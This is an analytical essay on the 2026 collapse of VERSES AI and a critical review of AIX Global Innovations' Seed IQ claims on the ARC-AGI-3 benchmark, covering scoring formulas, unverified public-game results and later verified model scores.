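### The end of AI research at VERSES

VERSES launched its main product, Genius, on 30 April 2025 as a platform on which businesses could build active inference models. Stockwatch's *Verses AI 1:3 rollback* (2025) put the company's market value at C$184 million on 19 June 2025, when it was about to merge every three shares into one. Such a merger does not change a company's value.

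VERSES was short of money by the autumn. Headlines in VERSES AI's *Featured Content* report staff cuts and a financing deal with a "notional value" of C$14 million, of which the first instalment was C$700,000. In his year-end letter, published in the company's newsletter, the chief executive acknowledged that many people had doubted whether the company could launch and sell a product, and said he was proud of what it had accomplished (VERSES AI, 2025).

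On 16 January 2026, VERSES announced that it was cutting its headcount by about half. Some executives also deferred their salaries, according to Stockwatch's *Verses AI slashes work force in half* (2026). The company's market value was by then about C$14 million.

Both founders of VERSES AI, Dan Mapes and chief executive Gabriel René, resigned from their jobs and from the board in February. The company said they left "for personal reasons". David Scott, a former Amazon Web Services executive who had joined the board the previous autumn, became interim chief executive. He planned to earn money quickly from financial services.

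On 18 June the Canadian investment regulator halted trading in VERSES's shares (*Canadian Investment Regulatory Organization Trading Halt*, 2026), and VERSES then announced that it would end its AI research and development. According to VERSES AI (2026), Scott had spent four months trying to raise money, find a merger partner or sell assets, but had closed no deal. The company also gave up its relationship with a "major global investment firm", apparently the customer whose expanded business it had advertised the previous autumn.

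Friston resigned as chief science officer, and the announcement gives no reason. The president, James Hendrickson, and the technology chief, Hari Thiruvengada, resigned over disagreements with the board, including over the company's failure to pay some employees wages they had earned.

Stockwatch's *Verses AI suspended by Cboe* (2026) reports that Cboe Canada suspended trading in VERSES shares at the close on 19 June and began a 90-day review of whether to delist them. The company was then worth C$3.7 million, 98 per cent less than a year earlier. The review period ended in mid-September, but it is unclear what the exchange decided.

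The company's failure doesn't refute active inference. VERSES blamed its limited capital and the time it still needed to reach the market, and a start-up with a good idea can still run out of money. Work on the theory has continued elsewhere. The June 2026 newsletter reports a study from Waymo, the self-driving car company, that uses active inference to model how human drivers avoid collisions, and lists Friston as a keynote speaker at a conference that July. Still, VERSES was the main attempt to turn the theory into a business, and its failure to find enough customers to survive counts against Holt's forecasts of rapid adoption.

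The Spatial Web Foundation is separate from VERSES, so it didn't automatically end with the company's research. Mapes was the foundation's director and a founder of VERSES, according to No Way Out's *Spatial Web + Active Inference*, and the February announcement covers only his positions at VERSES. It is unclear how active the foundation still is. IEEE publishes the standard and can keep it in force without the foundation or VERSES, but somebody has to finish the specifications and build the software, and VERSES, which had the strongest reason to do that work, has stopped.

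The damage to Holt's students depends on what they wanted from her courses. It doesn't affect whether the free energy principle is true, and anyone can still read the papers on RGMs and AXIOM. Students who took the courses expecting employers to adopt Genius have lost more.

Holt was already changing direction. By May 2026 AIX Global Innovations had rewritten her biography around Seed IQ, the control software it sells. The new version describes Learning Lab Central in one clause and leaves out the certification, the live classes, Smart Campus and VERSES. It predates the June announcement, so it can't be a response to it, although the founders had already left. She may still offer the courses, since there is little reason to list them in a biography written to sell software. It is unclear whether she has commented on the shutdown.

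## AIX Global Innovations and its Seed IQ benchmark results

AIX Global Media became AIX Global Innovations between August and December 2025. The company announced the new name together with a new partner, Denis Ovseyenko, and a software product, Seed IQ. In its undated summary of the announcement, the company wrote that it had "been entrusted with something extraordinary", which suggests that Ovseyenko already had the technology and brought it to Holt. But the company's *Founders* credits the combination of the two of them with making Seed IQ possible.

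Holt is chief executive and handles product strategy, marketing, partnerships and sales to large companies. Ovseyenko, co-founder and chief innovation officer, designs the software. His biography, AIX Global Innovations' *Who is Denis O.?*, credits him with nearly three decades of building large computer systems and lists Microsoft, Apple, Boeing, Mastercard and several banks among the organisations he has worked with. It gives no dates or job titles for this work and mentions no research papers. If the biography is accurate, he has good experience for building control software, but that doesn't show he has found a new kind of AI.

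The advisory board has five members. David Bray, who appeared with Holt on No Way Out, is a former chief information officer of the US communications regulator. JD Harriman is a patent lawyer who once worked for Apple. Mark Thiele comes from the data centre industry, Alan Silberberg runs a cybersecurity firm and Matt Baker works in business development. They could help the company protect and sell a product, but the company doesn't describe any of them as a researcher in active inference or machine learning.

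### What Seed IQ is supposed to do

The company sells Seed IQ as a control layer, software that sits above a business's existing systems and adjusts what they do as conditions change. It argues that businesses often run badly even when their forecasts are decent. A warehouse's managers may know that a delivery will be late, but somebody still has to reassign the forklifts, change the packing order and warn the drivers. Seed IQ is supposed to make these adjustments through many software agents that each deal with a local problem and stay consistent with one another.

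In ordinary active inference, each agent reduces its own free energy. The company describes Seed IQ's agents as sharing a "belief field", in which a change in one agent's beliefs spreads to the others until the whole field settles into the state with the least free energy. If one forklift detects a blocked aisle, the agents planning routes through it become less confident in those routes, without a central program issuing new orders. The idea is reasonable and builds on a long history. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have used belief propagation, a method in which neighbouring parts of a model pass probabilities to one another until they agree. They later showed that its stable answers correspond to stationary points of a kind of free energy.

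The company's most concrete example is a puzzle in which the program must fill in the areas of a grid that walls completely enclose. Each empty cell starts with an uncertain belief about whether it is inside or outside. Cells with a route to the edge of the grid stay "outside", while enclosed cells gradually become "inside". In this example, the beliefs settled in 11 steps. The company stresses that the program does not "flood", a reference to flood fill, the standard method that starts at the edge and marks every cell it can reach. But if each cell is updated from its neighbours, information about the edge still has to travel inward one cell at a time and stop at the walls, roughly as in a flood fill. The company says the result matches that of classical algorithms, so the example shows a different way of doing something computers could already do.

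Outsiders have very little public information for checking the larger claims. The company's publications are essays, and Seed IQ is closed-source. The name of its underlying engine, "ΑΩ FoB HMC", doesn't explain much about the method either. HMC usually stands for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a standard method for sampling from complicated probability distributions, but Ovseyenko's biography doesn't say what it stands for here. In contrast, VERSES, which gave up AI research in June 2026, had published papers on its methods.

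AIX Global Innovations' technology page, *A Different Class of Intelligence is Emerging*, covers quantum computing, energy and warehouses under the heading "preliminary results" and names no customers. The quantum results come from simulations in QuTiP, an open-source program that models quantum systems on ordinary computers. None of the company's pages on Seed IQ gives a patent number, but that isn't very telling because a US application filed in autumn 2025 would normally stay secret until about spring 2027.

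ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet co-founded. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few examples of a grid before and after a transformation and has to work out the rule. AIX Global Innovations' *ARC AGI 3 General Intelligence Benchmark* says that Seed IQ "solves" both versions, but it describes only two tasks in detail and gives no overall score. The company ran the tests on its own simulator, which it says makes every task fresh, yet it describes one of the two examples as "drawn directly from the dataset". Even an overall score from this simulator would be weak evidence, because the company decides how hard the tasks are.

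### Twenty levels

ARC-AGI-3 is a more serious test, and the company's results on it are much more specific. It consists of small video games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to experiment to find out what the keys do and how to win. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones.

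Three of the games, LS20, VC33 and FT09, were available before the official launch on 25 March 2026. The company says it first opened the developer toolkit on 13 March and by 15 March had solved all 20 levels in 536 actions. This put Seed IQ fourth on an unverified leaderboard, behind three people who tied at 528.

On 21 March, according to the company, LS20 became much harder without any announcement. The new version had objects that pushed the player around, moving targets and a limited number of lives. The company has before-and-after screenshots, and ARC Prize's changelog, which lists new versions of 15 games, doesn't include LS20, so the complaint about a silent change seems plausible. Seed IQ then solved all 20 levels again, this time in 681 actions:

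| Game | Levels | Human baseline (actions) | Seed IQ (actions) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LS20 | 7 | 546 | 433 | 86.46% |
| VC33 | 7 | 307 | 173 | 100% |
| FT09 | 6 | 163 | 75 | 100% |

The average of the three scores is 95.5%, which the company reports as 95%.

It may look odd that LS20 scored below 100% with 113 fewer actions than the human baseline. The reason is that ARC Prize scores every level separately. The formula is

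level score = (baseline actions ÷ player's actions)²

The Decoder reported that the baseline at the time was set by the second-best of ten first-time human players. No level could score more than 100%, so a player who used half the baseline got no extra credit. Using twice the baseline earned only 25%. Later levels also count for more. In a game with seven levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 7, out of a total of 28.

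One poor level is enough to explain the score. Suppose Seed IQ matched or beat the baseline on the first six levels of LS20, but took 148 actions on the last level, where the baseline was 100. Its score for that level would be (100/148)², or about 46%. Since the last level counts for a quarter of the game's score, the total would be 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.46, or about 86%. The company hasn't published its action counts for each level, so the real pattern may be different.

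In April 2026, ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median player and raised the cap on each level to 115%, so that a good level can make up for a bad one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that under the old rules, players could beat the baseline by a wide margin on most of a game and still lose points for one weak level. The same play by Seed IQ would probably score higher under the new rules.

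The arithmetic is correct, but it is less clear what the action counts measure. The human baselines come from people who had never seen the games, and they include the actions those people took to work out the rules. The company doesn't say how many times Seed IQ had played the games before the reported runs. The toolkit lets developers run games on their own computers at more than 2,000 frames per second, so a program could practise thousands of times and then submit one clean run.

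The first result looks like a practised run. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) noted that persistent players had reduced their action counts to the theoretical minimum. The three people tied at 528 had probably found the shortest route, or one very close to it. If so, Seed IQ used at most about eight extra actions to learn how three unfamiliar games worked over 20 levels, which is very hard to believe of a first attempt. The later LS20 run is more plausible as a first encounter with the new obstacles, but the company would need to publish a full record of its attempts to show that it was one.

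### The hidden games

Critics mainly object that nobody has run Seed IQ on the hidden games. Of ARC-AGI-3's 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are "semi-private" and used to test commercial models through their makers' servers, and 55 are fully private and used for the annual competition. The foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), says that the official leaderboard will never report scores on the public games, because the foundation can't rule out that a developer studied them. The foundation also released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human players' moves.

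The paper also describes an experiment with LS20, FT09 and VC33, the same three games that the company used for Seed IQ. The foundation hired researchers to use these games to build general-purpose harnesses, meaning software around a language model that manages its memory and tools. It then tested the harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers hadn't seen. In a variant of one game, a harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, the model scored 0% with or without it. A system that does well on those three games may therefore fail completely on another.

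The foundation calls the public games easier in its paper but harder than the semi-private ones in its current testing policy. The objection doesn't depend on difficulty, because the hidden games use different mechanics and so show whether a system can learn a game its developers have never seen.

The company says it has not run the hidden games because Seed IQ is closed-source and an official evaluation would mean publishing the code. The rules largely support this. ARC Prize says participants in the 2026 competition had to "open source their solutions before receiving official private evaluation scores". Outside the competition, a small developer can apply for a verified score but must open-source the full solution. ARC Prize staff check the code, run it on the semi-private games for no more than 12 hours and $10,000, and accept the result only if it is within 15 percentage points of the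 public score. Commercial models can stay closed, but their makers must earn more than $10 million a month, so that customers' demands matter more to them than the benchmark. AIX is a young company that names no customers, so it is unlikely to qualify.

AIX Global Innovations could probably have entered the contest without publishing its code, received a provisional score and given up the prize money. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* makes open code a condition for winning prizes, but competitors seem to have received leaderboard scores before they published anything. The June milestone prize was for leading entrants who released their code by a deadline. One of the winners told ARC Prize that his results on public games had been a poor guide to his place on the leaderboard, so he must have had both. AIX Global Innovations would still have had to upload its only product to Kaggle, the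 Google-owned site that hosted the contest, and a company might understandably refuse to do that.

But the open-source rule doesn't explain why the company's benchmark page covers only the original three of the 25 public games. Since the launch, anyone has been able to download all 25 and post a score without showing any code. Results on the other 22 would still be unverified, but they would be much harder to dismiss, particularly if an independent observer watched the first attempt at each. The company could also ask a university group to design a few new games and test Seed IQ on them under a confidentiality agreement.

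Other developers have since reported results on the whole public set. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) describes a system in which language models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and plan with it. The team disclosed that it reran low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better score. In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported 100% for an agent system built on Claude Opus 5, which scored 30% without the system. These results are no more verified than Seed IQ's, but they cover more than eight times as many games.

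### Why StochasticGoose fell

AIX Global Innovations cites the falling score of another program, StochasticGoose, to argue that Seed IQ is "a fundamentally different kind of intelligence". StochasticGoose scored 12.58% in 2025 but only 0.25% when the benchmark launched in March 2026. The company attributes the drop to the new complexity of LS20 and says it exposed a "structural failure" in deep learning.

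The two scores come from different tests, neither of which counted the public game LS20, so a change to LS20 can't explain the difference. StochasticGoose scored 12.58% when it won a contest in August 2025, which ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition* describes as a test on three private games. The 0.25% comes from what the company calls the new official leaderboard, which doesn't count public games under the foundation's stated policy.

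There are two better explanations. One is the scoring, since the foundation's description of the 2025 formula doesn't mention squaring. Squaring alone would reduce the score of a program with 12.58% efficiency on every level to about 1.6%. The other is that the foundation changed the kind of games it made. StochasticGoose was essentially an improved random search that used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen and tried those first. It needed 255,964 actions to complete 18 levels. After the contest, the foundation admitted that some of the preview games had been too easy to beat this way. For the full benchmark, it rejected any level that a random player could win more than once in 10,000 attempts.

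So the fall shows that the foundation succeeded in blocking random search. It is weak evidence about deep learning in general and doesn't show how Seed IQ would have done on the same hidden games. The company also wrongly calls StochasticGoose the ARC team's own agent. An outside group, Tufa Labs, built it and won the June milestone prize with a successor, The Duck, in which a language model plays by writing and running Python code.

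### The verified scores by December 2026

In March 2026, the company had good reason to say that other systems were failing. The best language model scored 0.50% on the hidden games at launch, and the best verified score in July was only 7.78%. Scores then rose very quickly. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported the results that the foundation released on 4 December.

| Month (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
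|---|---|---|---|
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, using features designed by the model's maker. The standard scores are better for comparing models, while the adapter scores are closer to what a model can do in normal use. In the separate competition, where programs had to run without internet access, Tufa Labs came first with 72.56%. No one claimed the $700,000 grand prize for a score of 100%.

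These results contradict the company's claim that deep learning systems fail when they encounter unfamiliar rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model, with the adapter, used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The model did this by writing down a compact set of rules for each game as it played, which is close to what the company says only a system like Seed IQ can do.

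Seed IQ could still have a cost advantage. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000, so a program that learned the same games on an ordinary computer would be remarkable, even with a lower score. The company says Seed IQ needs no pretraining and can be "capital-efficient", but its benchmark page doesn't list the hardware used or the cost of the runs.
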